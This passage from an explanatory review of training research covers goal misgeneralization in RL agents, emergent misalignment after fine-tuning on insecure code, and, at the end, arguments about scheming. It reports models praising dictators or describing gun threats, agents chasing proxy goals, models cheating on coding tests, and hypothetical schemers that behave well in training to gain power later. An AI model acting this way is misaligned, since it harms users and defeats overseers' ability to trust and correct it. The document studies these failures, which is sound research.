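| More "almost nested" strings | rose for Nested, barely changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | fell for both, much more for Nested | 0.497 |

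With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. With the "almost equal" strings, more networks learned Nested than before. Wang and Murfet had designed the "almost equal" strings to favor Nested by making Equal-Count more complex, but the strings made Nested simpler instead. They suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, may fail for changes of this size.

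In both cases, the networks shifted toward the algorithm whose coefficient had improved relative to the other's. This is good evidence that the coefficient is related to what training selects, but weaker evidence that it causes the selection, because new training strings also change the gradients from the first step onward and could have redirected training in some other way.

### Program length and tolerance of errors

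The free energy formula resembles a description length, and two recent papers make the connection to programs precise. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) assign a local learning coefficient to a Turing machine, an idealized computer that follows a fixed table of instructions. One table cannot ordinarily change gradually into another, so Murfet and Troiani allow each entry to be misread with some probability. This places all the tables in a continuous space where volumes can be defined.

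If misreading an entry does not affect the answers, the loss is flat in that direction. One of the paper's examples is a small machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. The machine ran for two steps on each of the six strings of one or two letters. Of the 30 possible kinds of single misreading, 24 never changed an answer. If only those 24 are allowed, the learning coefficient is at most 6, half its value for a bowl-shaped minimum in 24 dimensions.

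Two machines that compute the same function can have different learning coefficients, so the posterior can favor one algorithm over the other. All the machines have tables of the same size, so the difference cannot come from code length. A low coefficient here reflects a different kind of simplicity, which is tolerance of errors.

Troiani and Murfet connect the coefficient to Solomonoff induction and its preference for short programs. They construct a single program that imitates a Bayesian model. It uses random bits to choose a region of weight space according to the prior, then narrows the region as it produces more data. The narrowing is fast enough that the error at step t is at most 1/t² nats. These errors add up to at most π²/6, so the program gives any dataset a probability within a factor of about 5 of the Bayesian model's. For data that the model can describe, it follows that

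−log M(data) ≤ nL + λ log n + smaller terms

where M is the probability under Solomonoff induction. The smaller terms include the length of the program that describes the model.

The result is only an upper bound, since some unrelated program might describe the data much more briefly. It also does not show that the solution with the lowest coefficient is the shortest program for the task. The construction was inspired by an earlier code by Urdshals and colleagues, which is closer to the compression account of the last section. In that code, the sender describes a distribution first and then the data. The message is longer than it would be if the true distribution were already known, by λ log n plus smaller terms. The description of a rule therefore grows slowly with the amount of data, because more data justify describing the weights more precisely.

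### When the simpler solution is the wrong one

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use the free energy formula to argue that good training data may not be enough to align an AI system. Suppose developers write a perfect specification, so that the intended behavior has the lowest possible loss. That behavior may depend on many special cases and fine moral distinctions. A cruder strategy that complies on most training inputs would have a slightly higher loss but might need fewer effective weights. The Bayesian posterior then favors the cruder strategy as long as

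n / log n < (difference in λ) / (difference in loss)

In the example above, the right-hand side is 5 / 0.0001 = 50,000, which n / log n reaches at about 670,000 examples, so enough data would fix the problem. But if the cruder strategy fits the training data exactly as well as the other, more data of the same kind make the problem worse. Developers would then have to add examples on which the two strategies differ, or change the coefficients as in the parentheses experiment.

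The argument shows that such a failure is possible, but not how likely it is. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues do not measure the coefficient of any intended or unintended goal, and the claim that the unintended one is simpler is an assumption. In one of the image tasks described earlier, the digit was both the simpler feature and the intended one. Levine notes that the theory does not guarantee that the selected solution is the intended one, and it does not guarantee the opposite either.

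### Gradient descent and the posterior

The main objection is that the formula describes Bayesian learning, while engineers train networks with SGD. Wang and Murfet call the link between the two a hypothesis, and Levine lists it as an open problem.

Gradient descent can sample from a posterior if its noise has the right form. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives which prior this implies for training on the full dataset with weight decay, very small steps and added Gaussian noise. This prior is a Gaussian whose variance is the temperature divided by the weight decay. In the long run, the distribution of the starting weights stops affecting the result, though in ordinary training it can matter a great deal, as the sampling tests on small digit tasks showed.

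*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) proves that a single step of SGD is exactly a Bayesian update of the mean if the prior is Gaussian and the loss is replaced by a linear approximation. But the next step starts from a Gaussian of the original width, whereas a Bayesian learner's distribution would narrow with each example. The λ log n term comes from that narrowing. The equivalence therefore holds for each step but does not imply that the final network is a sample from the posterior.

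Experiments give some support to the link between SGD and the Bayesian posterior. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work by Carroll and colleagues on transformers that learn to solve regression problems from examples in their input. SGD first approached a general solution with a lower estimated learning coefficient, then moved to a memorizing solution with a higher coefficient and a lower loss. As the sample size n grows, the Bayesian posterior would move between these solutions in the same order, but in this work the number of training steps grew instead.

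Cullen and colleagues studied grokking in 100 training runs of small networks on addition modulo 53. The coefficient, estimated from training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen sums improved. This fits the prediction that the general solution has the lower coefficient. But because the dataset was fixed, the formula favored the same solution throughout, yet SGD spent a long time near the memorizing one. They conclude that the theory can rank the solutions, but optimization dynamics determine when training moves between them.

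The parentheses networks are also hard to explain as samples from the posterior. Their mean accuracy of 0.310 suggests that roughly 31 of the 100 original networks learned Nested, so the odds favored Equal-Count by about 2.2 to 1, or 0.8 nats. With 100,000 training strings, a difference of only 0.07 between the coefficients would produce those odds. If SGD were sampling from the posterior, the two coefficients would have to be almost identical, or other terms would have to cancel the difference. A simpler explanation is that the random starting weights partly determined which rule each network learned, and Li and colleagues did find that the proportions depended on the initialization.

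The optimizer's effect on the solution is also a problem for the hypothesis. A solution's learning coefficient depends on the data, the architecture and the loss, but not on the training method. Yet in the experiment with seven sources and seven output channels, SGD and simplified Muon reached different solutions that fit equally well, so at most one of them can have been following the posterior.

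## Agents trained where two goals agree

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and training strengthens the behavior that earned reward. Two goals can tie, as the two algorithms did on the parentheses task. If pursuing either goal earns the same reward in every training situation, the reward cannot determine which one the agent learns.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) showed experimentally for the first time that training where two goals agree can lead to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This differs from failing at the task. For example, Langosco and colleagues' slides on the paper describe an agent that can no longer play properly after the contrast of the images it sees is changed. Goal misgeneralization also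 differs from rewarding the wrong thing, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls goal misspecification. One of the report's examples is an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

Friedl and colleagues, who defined when an environment is ambiguous between two goals, also formally define goal misgeneralization. In their definition, the agent is optimal for the intended goal on every training distribution, but on the new distributions it is optimal for some other goal and does very badly on the intended one. They don't specify how badly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out a similar gap in the 2022 definition, which required low reward without setting a threshold. Real agents are never exactly optimal, so experimenters usually check instead that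 an agent still plays well and reliably reaches the substitute goal.

### CoinRun

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is always at the right end. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they ran to the end of the level, collecting the coin only if they happened to hit it on the way. The website *Goal Misgeneralization* has videos of this behavior, but its makers call them cherry-picked, so they don't indicate how often it happens.

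Getting the coin and reaching the end of the level earned exactly the same reward in training, so something other than the reward favored the end, but the experiment doesn't identify what. "Reach the end" describes many policies, such as running right whenever possible or heading for the last wall. A goal's prior probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the policies that fit it, so training may have selected this goal because many policies fit it, not because any one of them is especially simple.

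Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues also found that moving the coin in 2% of the training levels prevented the failure. They did not try smaller shares.

### Mazes with few separating levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* varied this share over a much wider range. In each of its three environments, a mouse moves through randomly generated mazes on a 13 × 13 grid. A level separates the goals if some policy that is optimal for the proxy (the substitute goal) earns less than the best possible return on the true goal. Return is total reward, discounted for delay.

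The researchers mixed separating levels into the training data at shares from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained on none and on nothing else. They then tested each agent on 256 levels, nearly all of them separating. Ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, needed these shares to learn the true goal:

| Environment | True goal | Proxy | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | go to the top-left corner | about 10% |
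| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

Below these shares, agents still did well on levels where the two goals agreed. On levels where the goals required different behavior, they earned low returns on the true goal and high returns on the proxy, which fits the definition of goal misgeneralization.

Each agent in the first two environments trained for 200 million steps, or about 1.6 million mazes at 128 steps per maze. When the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of mazes, the agent trained on about 16,000 such mazes, and in the first environment it still learned the proxy goal.

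Training levels that separate the two goals may have little effect if they are rare. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share α of the training levels separates the goals, and training stops at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each separating level, so it loses at most α on average. Training may therefore stop at this policy if α ≤ ε. Like the lemma of Friedl and colleagues, this proves only that the failure is possible. Whether it happens depends on which near-optimal policies training favors.

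As a remedy, the researchers studied minimizing regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own, on the levels where it is largest. A mouse that ignores cheese has high regret when the cheese is far from the corner, so an adversary that looks for high regret will choose such levels more often. The researchers prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of levels. A policy that loses more than ε of return by pursuing the proxy therefore can't meet this standard, even if the prior favors it.

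Practical methods only approximate this. PLR stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and replays them, and ACCEL also makes altered copies of them. The researchers estimated regret by comparing the agent's latest return either with the highest it had earned on that level or with the true maximum, which they could calculate for these small mazes.

In the first environment, every regret-based method learned the true goal with a 1% share of separating levels, and some did so with a smaller share. ACCEL with the true maximum was the most robust, doing very well in all three environments at every share above zero, including one level in 100,000. PLR with the estimated maximum was the least robust regret-based method overall. But in keys and chests, ACCEL with the estimated maximum did worse than ordinary training. High returns were hard to reach by chance on the separating levels there,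 so the method underestimated how much better the agent could do.

When the two goals agreed on every training level, ACCEL succeeded only if its alterations could create levels where they disagreed. The method therefore needs access to such levels and a correct reward on them.

The agents did not always switch completely from one goal to the other. The researchers kept the walls and starting point of one maze fixed and placed the cheese in 122 different positions. As the share of separating levels rose, agents found the cheese in more of these positions, but some still failed to find it in certain positions. Going to the corner and going to the cheese are two ends of a range of policies, and a prior over just those two goals would leave out the policies in between.

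### From loss to regret

In supervised learning, the free energy formula weighs a solution's loss against its local learning coefficient λ. Elliott and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret. Their posterior over weights is

p(w | D) ∝ exp(−n G_n(w)) p(w)

where G_n(w) is the estimated regret of the policy with weights w, based on n recorded episodes. A different policy may have produced those episodes, so the estimate weights each one by how much more or less likely the policy being judged was to produce it. For a region around a solution with regret G, the formula becomes

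F ≈ nG + λ log n

The proof requires that no episode's return exceed the best expected return from its starting point. This holds, for example, when actions have no random effects and the network can express an optimal policy.

As with loss, the posterior favors a simple policy with higher regret until n is large enough to outweigh the difference in λ. Elliott and colleagues therefore predicted that training would move in sudden steps from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

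They tested this with a version of cheese in the corner that had no inner walls. The mouse and the cheese occupied an 11 × 11 grid, which has only 14,520 possible arrangements, so the researchers could calculate regret exactly. In the main runs, the cheese was in the corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. Training typically went through three stages. The table gives the mean estimate of λ over 25 networks, with the standard deviation in parentheses:

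| Stage | Policy | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 (6) |
| 2 | goes to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 (47) |
| 3 | takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 (85) |

Regret fell and λ rose sharply at each transition, as predicted. The second policy is close to goal misgeneralization, and a developer who stopped training at that stage would have an agent that heads for the corner. When the mouse and cheese are placed at random, the agent finds the cheese only if the cheese is above the mouse, to its left, or both, which is true of about 29% of arrangements.

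The order of the stages supports the theory only weakly, because other accounts also predict that networks learn a crude policy before a precise one. The timing of the switch between policies would be a stricter test. The regrets of the second and third policies differ by about 0.37, given the grid's geometry and the experiment's discount factor of 0.98. Their λ values differ by about 203, so the formula predicts a switch at roughly 4,600 episodes. But this number depends on the units of reward, since doubling every reward would lower it to about 2,100 without changing which policy is best.

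The discount factor also affected which stages agents went through. With a factor of 0.99 and the cheese in a random place in 60% or 70% of episodes, agents skipped the corner stage and went directly from the first stage to the third. Shortest paths to the cheese were optimal at both discount factors, so a setting can affect whether an agent goes through a corner-seeking stage without changing the best policy.

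### Policies with identical regret

To learn which goal the posterior favors when the two tie, we would need to compare the second and third policies on levels where the cheese is always in the corner. Both have zero regret there, so the difference in free energy comes from λ and smaller terms. Elliott and colleagues measured the values 126 and 329 on a mixture of levels that separates the goals, so we can't use those values for this comparison.

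They also estimated λ using only levels with the cheese in the corner. The estimate often jumped or changed slope when a network moved from the second policy to the third, even though its regret on those levels did not reflect the change. This suggests that λ can contain information about a policy that its regret does not. But the estimates varied so much, both within and between runs, that they don't establish which policy has the lower λ, which we would need to know to make a simplicity argument about these two goals.

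The original prior density could also matter. Elliott and colleagues note that its contribution can be important when n is small, and that changing the prior can delay or eliminate a transition.

### Perception, order and exploration

Training may select the proxy goal because it is easier to perceive. In cheese on a dish, the agent's input is a stack of grids of 0s and 1s. One grid marks the cheese, but in the main minimax regret experiments six identical grids marked the dish. With only one dish grid, even ordinary training was fairly robust when there were few separating levels. Adding copies made ordinary training much more likely to produce dish-seeking agents. The rewards and the two goals were the same throughout, so any prior over goals here depends on how the input represents them.

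This explanation overlaps with the weight prior. Suppose each first-layer weight has an independent Gaussian prior with variance σ². A unit's response to the dish is the sum of six weights, so it has variance 6σ², compared with σ² for the cheese. Weight decay also favors the dish, because six equal weights can produce a response of size r with a penalty of r²/6, compared with r² for the cheese's single weight. Since all six weights receive the same gradient, the response to the dish also changes six times as fast as the response to the cheese. The prior density, the penalty and the optimizer all favor the dish, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

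*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* trained agents to find an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Color and shape fit the reward equally well, but when the agents later had to choose between two objects, shape usually influenced their choices more. Those choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. The order in which an agent earns rewards could also matter.

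Agents trained on a second object still valued features of the first. The study models this by giving each feature a value and assuming that training raises the total for the rewarded object to a fixed target. Suppose the target is 10 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 5 each. A red cross is then already worth 5, so training on it adds only 2.5 each to red and cross. The agent now values a red diamond at 12.5 and the red cross, its latest target, at 10. If it had trained on the red cross first, it would prefer the red cross.

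However, a version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well, so order explains a fairly small part of the differences among them. The experiments also used one architecture and one random seed per training sequence.

Exploration is a third possible explanation. An agent produces its own training data, unlike a classifier with a fixed dataset. A mouse that has learned to run to the corner rarely finds cheese elsewhere, so it gets little reward for looking. This could help explain why 16,000 separating mazes were not enough. Longer training helped somewhat in cheese on a dish. With a 0.1% share, ordinary training gradually stopped producing dish-seeking agents after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, ordinary training was less robust even after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

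Exploration cannot explain the results in this way when no training level separates the goals. In CoinRun, an agent that explored every level completely would still have found the coin only at the end. The CoinRun results are therefore better evidence about which goal training selects when both earn the same reward. The shares in the maze experiments measure how much contrary reward it takes to overcome the proxy's advantages, including any from exploration.

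### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different result when one part of training changes and the rest stays the same:

| Explanation | Change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy is easier to perceive | give the cheese six grids and the dish one | agents switch to the cheese |
| The proxy earned reward earlier | present the same episodes in reverse order | agents' goals change |
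| The agent reached the proxy first | train every agent on the same recorded episodes | the proxy loses its advantage |
| The function prior favors the proxy | sample random networks that fit the tied levels | as many pursue the proxy as after training |

The last comparison, between randomly sampled and trained networks, is the most direct measurement of a prior over goals. The grid and network must be small enough for random sampling, and the experiment must record which goal each sampled network pursues when the two diverge. If the sampled networks split evenly while nearly all trained ones go to the corner, the optimizer is responsible for the preference. If both groups mostly go to the corner, repeating the sampling with wider and narrower Gaussians would show whether the preference comes from the weight distribution or the architecture.

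## Language models fine-tuned on narrow data

The classifiers and agents described so far started training from random weights. Language models usually learn in stages, and each stage after the first starts from the previous stage's weights. Pretraining teaches a model to predict large amounts of text, and post-training turns it into a helpful assistant. Developers then often fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. When several functions fit the new data, which one training favors depends largely on the earlier stages, not on the bell curve from which the first weights were drawn.

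In the earlier example of two inputs that always agree, the weights on x₁ and x₂ had to add up to 10, and a Gaussian prior centered on zero favored (5, 5). Suppose pretraining left the weights at (8, 0). Both weights get the same gradient during fine-tuning, so each rises by 1 and training ends at (9, 1). The weights (5, 5) would fit just as well, but the model keeps its initial reliance on x₁. A Gaussian prior centered on the pretrained weights would also favor (9, 1).

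### Insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The models then praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The models gave these answers openly, so the effect is not evidence of scheming.

Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The broad misalignment largely disappeared when the requests presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain the effect.

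Many models do not show this effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, then compared training on insecure code with training on secure code in 12 open models. The models had to complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship". After training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun. Only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned after insecure-code training in both training runs. Three others were significantly more misaligned in one of the two runs. Smaller models show the effect more readily after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which many later experiments use.

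### Two policies that fit the same data

The insecure-code dataset contains only programming requests. A narrow policy would write insecure code and otherwise behave as before, while a broad policy would behave harmfully on every subject. The two policies fit the data equally well if they give the same probabilities to the code in the dataset.

Training can reach policies close to the narrow one. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and looked for the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, this copy had already learned 93% of the insecure-code skill on average. Broad misalignment appeared only later, perhaps because the broad policy fits the data slightly better, or perhaps only because it takes longer to form. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations,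 because skill at writing insecure code is not the same as training loss.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) looked for better-behaved solutions with the same loss. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice using different learning rate schedules, and searched for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower loss was also better aligned. The largest alignment advantage in such a pair was about 17 points out of 100 when measured on 24 questions, but it shrank to about 2 points on 320 questions, so most of the apparent difference was noise. How well a run fit the financial data largely determined how misaligned it became.

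This suggests that the preference for the broad solution is robust to the learning schedule, at least for one model and one dataset. The team did not compare optimizers, although the choice of optimizer had determined the solution in the experiment with seven sources and seven output channels. They also cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that the broad solution is easier to reach and more stable than the narrow one.

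### Removing and adding a persona

Nadaf compares two explanations for why the effect is broad. On the inference account, bad code or advice is evidence about the kind of author the model should imitate, and a change in that assumed author affects answers on every subject. On the accumulation account, the weight changes that serve the narrow task also happen to disturb other behavior.

Nadaf looked for a representation of a text's author in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the response was identical, the difference in the model's activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) came from the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four main directions in which the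 activations differed, out of 5,120 dimensions. The resulting subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

Nadaf then removed the shared subspace from the model or added it, with these results:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0%, down from 27.7% | 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Remove it from activations only when the fine-tuned model answers | reduced by 36% | no reduction with a random subspace |
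| Add it to the model without fine-tuning | up to 45.4%, from 0.0% | no misalignment with a random vector |
| Remove it from gradients during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with nothing removed |

The first and third rows are good evidence that this representation existed before the harmful training and can cause broad misalignment. The last row shows that training doesn't need to change the weights along these directions. Other weight changes can lead the model to use the same representation when it answers.

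However, removing the subspace also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained on. Its score on that task fell from 0.902 to zero, so the removal did not leave a narrow policy in place of the broad one. The model may have become unable to represent a bad character at all. If so, the experiment does not show why training selects the broad policy when both are available.

The evidence for the inference account is also mixed. With identical code, the first training step raised the model's preference for misaligned answers about 7% more when the request was ordinary than when it described a security course. But after 375 steps, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time when trained on the ordinary requests and 4.5 to 8.0% of the time when trained on the security course requests. In this model, the contrast that first suggested the inference account was absent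 or reversed.

Singular learning theory suggests another possible reason for the preference, which is that the loss might stay unusually flat along some direction, making the broad solution easy to reach. Nadaf found no such direction. Along the weight directions that the misaligned models shared, the original model's loss rose like an ordinary bowl, with about seven times the total curvature of a matched set of random directions. However, this result describes the loss around the starting weights and doesn't establish whether the narrow or the broad solution has the lower learning coefficient.

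### What pretraining contributes

Nadaf took the subspace from a model that had already gone through post-training, so either pretraining or post-training could have produced it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) followed similar directions through the training of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published copies from many stages. Directions for traits such as "evil" and "sycophantic" appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early directions to the finished assistant's activations made its answers show the traits. Pretraining therefore produces usable directions for such traits, although they continue to change. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining, where 1 would mean the same direction.

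Another way to study this prior is to change the pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did so with four models, some much less misaligned than others before fine-tuning. All four still became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. Changing a model's usual behavior may therefore do little to change how it generalizes from harmful examples.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of text these representations come from. They used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features. Strengthening one feature, associated with requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant, made 62% of one model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Among a million web documents, those that activated such features most strongly often described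 villains, domination and harmful agency.

Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. Either the question-and-answer format or the model-written phrasing could explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues' experiments support the format explanation, because human-written answers to chemistry questions from an online forum also caused broad misalignment.

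In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the model takes on a general evil persona. They kept the content of three datasets but rewrote advice as code, or code as advice. On average, misalignment was about half as common when the data was in code form. They also compared the directions that separate misaligned from aligned answers in models trained on different data. Removing a medical-advice model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in an insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. If all misaligned models shared a single direction, the two removals would have had the same effect.

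On this account, bad behavior spreads to prompts that the original model represents similarly to the training data. The preference would still come from pretraining and post-training, but through the similarity of prompts instead of the choice of a character.

### Predicting how far behavior spreads

If the preference exists before fine-tuning, researchers should be able to predict the outcome from it. Li and colleagues measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the center of the training data in the original model's activations. Closer prompts produced more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. But they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation, so distance will predict the answers to individual prompts less well.

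Zhang and colleagues used activations from before fine-tuning to predict alignment scores for individual prompts afterwards. The activations explained 20 to 50% of the variation in scores. Part of the rest probably depends on the fine-tuning data, since otherwise different datasets would have produced almost the same pattern of scores.

Training context also matters. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models to show one of four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins or cheating on programming tests. Each model trained under one of 15 system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's question. The researchers studied how much the behavior depended on the training prompt, and predicted that it would spread more widely if that prompt put the model close to its default state.

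Zhao and colleagues measured how close each context was to the model's default, using activations from before fine-tuning. Behavior trained in contexts farther from the default tended to spread less, with average correlations between distance and narrowness of 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model. To test whether distance caused the narrowing, they first trained the model to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it did by default. When they then taught it to cheat under that prompt, the gap between its cheating rates under that prompt and under others fell from 18.5 percentage points to about zero. They say that distance predicts which contexts will produce narrower behavior, but not how far a particular behavior will spread.

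Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, offer numerical predictions. They found that the rate of a behavior on a new subject is related to its rate on the training subject by

Φ⁻¹(new rate) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(training-subject rate)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The constants α and β depend on the two subjects. For example, if α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time should give unsafe advice on the new subject about 54% of the time. If its medical rate were 50%, its rate on the new subject should be about 31%.

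They tested the formula by fitting it to four models and predicting a fifth. In 50 tests on unsafe advice, the median R² was 0.67, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the fifth model's average. Seven of these tests scored below 0. In 40 tests on sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, the median was 0.94. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviors.

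These predictions require the rate on the training subject after fine-tuning, as well as data from other models on both subjects. They can save developers some testing on new subjects, but they don't forecast the outcome before training starts. Rates also depend on the criteria used to judge the answers, so comparing raw rates between studies can be misleading. Of the same medical and do-it-yourself answers, 25.4% were unsafe by the team's own criteria, while 4.3% were misaligned by the criteria of Betley and colleagues.

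Changing the strength of weight decay or the size of the trainable update barely changed β, so these settings mainly affected how strongly the model learned the behavior. The choice of layers to train mattered more here than the strength of weight decay. For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers usually gave a smaller β than training only the first three. Among pairs of runs with similar training-subject rates of at least 50%, the median rate on other subjects was about 28 percentage points lower when only the last three layers were trained.

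### Measured prior or analogy

Researchers measured the function prior of the seven-digit networks by drawing random weights and counting how often each function appeared. None of these fine-tuning studies did the equivalent, which would be to draw many sets of weights near the pretrained ones, keep those that fit the fine-tuning data, and count how many produce broad misalignment. A pretrained model's next-word probabilities can be measured, but they don't give the probabilities of the policies that fine-tuning might produce.

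The persona explanation treats the model as a mixture of possible authors. As *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes it, insecure code is more consistent with malicious or subversive characters than with a competent assistant, so training shifts the model toward those characters. Suppose a model initially gives odds of 999 to 1 that the author is careful rather than malicious. If a careful author would write insecure code in 1% of replies and a malicious one in 50%, each insecure reply multiplies the odds of malice by 50, and after two replies the odds are about 2.5 to 1 that the author is malicious. If the user asks for insecure code to teach a class, both authors would be about equally likely to supply it, so the odds would barely change.

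This explains the educational control, but taken literally it predicts more misalignment than was observed. After 6,000 examples, the probability that the author was malicious would be close to 1, yet most of the model's answers to unrelated questions remained acceptable. This might be because the assumed author behaves badly only occasionally, or because fine-tuning does not follow Bayes' rule closely. For now, calling pretrained weights a prior is an analogy, though the experiments that add and remove representations give it some support.

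The analogy also breaks down in how fine-tuning treats earlier data. Let D₁ be the data from pretraining and post-training and D₂ the fine-tuning data. A Bayesian learner would use both:

p(w | D₁, D₂) ∝ p(D₂ | w) p(D₁ | w) p(w)

The broad policy fits D₂ as well as the narrow policy does, but it fits D₁ badly, because post-training contains many ordinary questions with helpful answers. Ordinary fine-tuning measures fit only to D₂, so D₁ influences the result only through the starting weights.

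Zhao and colleagues restored some of the missing constraint by penalizing changes in the model's responses under its default prompt. Without the penalty, a Qwen model trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. With the penalty, the rates were 61.0% and 4.5%. The model could therefore learn the narrow policy, and it did so once the objective distinguished that policy from the broad one.

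### Forgetting earlier training

Emergent misalignment might result from a model losing the effects of its post-training rather than learning a new character. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared three versions of a Qwen coding model: the pretrained model, the assistant made from it, and that assistant after training on insecure code. The assistant gave a low probability to an answer about wanting to kill people, while the pretrained and insecure-code versions gave it much higher, similar probabilities. Giordani concludes that fine-tuning eroded the earlier alignment and let the pretrained model's behavior return.

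Some later results fit this account. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more (the correlation between initial alignment and deterioration was −0.60), as we would expect if they had more to lose. They caution that this could reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. In Zhang and colleagues' chemistry experiment, the most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the most upvoted caused some, so harmful content isn't always necessary to cause it.

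Forgetting cannot easily explain why the content of the fine-tuning data matters so much. Nadaf found that 1.0% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on benign data from four subjects, compared with 26.9% after training on the same amount of bad data. Giordani found that identical insecure code produced different, often opposing gradients depending on whether the request was educational. The fine-tuned models also don't simply revert to the pretrained model. Across individual questions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.3 between the fine-tuned models' alignment scores and the pretrained model's.

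The earlier alignment may also be suppressed instead of erased. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a small amount of benign data could reverse the misalignment, even when the data was unrelated to alignment. Such data is unlikely to have retaught the model its lost behavior from scratch. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes measuring each model's change from its own starting point and pairing every harmful dataset with a matched benign one. This would separate the effect of harmful content from the damage that any fine-tuning does.

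## Counting and simplicity arguments about scheming

The misaligned models in the fine-tuning experiments gave harmful answers openly, so anyone who asked them a few unrelated questions could see the problem. Scheming would be harder to notice, because a schemer behaves well in training, expecting this to bring it power later, and so can earn the same reward as a model that means well. People estimating how likely scheming is have therefore argued mostly about how many goals would lead to it and how simple those goals are.

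### Carlsmith's counting argument

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, put the probability of scheming at about 25%. The estimate is for an AI somewhat better than humans that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and learned by standard methods on long real-world tasks. Carlsmith defines goals relative to an episode, which is roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes a model to collect reward. Four kinds of model could score well:

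- A training saint wants what the developers are rewarding.
- A misgeneralized model wants something else that happens to earn the same reward, like the mouse that runs to the corner where the cheese always is.
- A reward seeker wants the reward itself, and only within the episode.
- A schemer wants something beyond the episode, such as more paperclips in the world, and collects reward as a way to gain the power to get it.

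The strict form of the counting argument has three premises and a conclusion:

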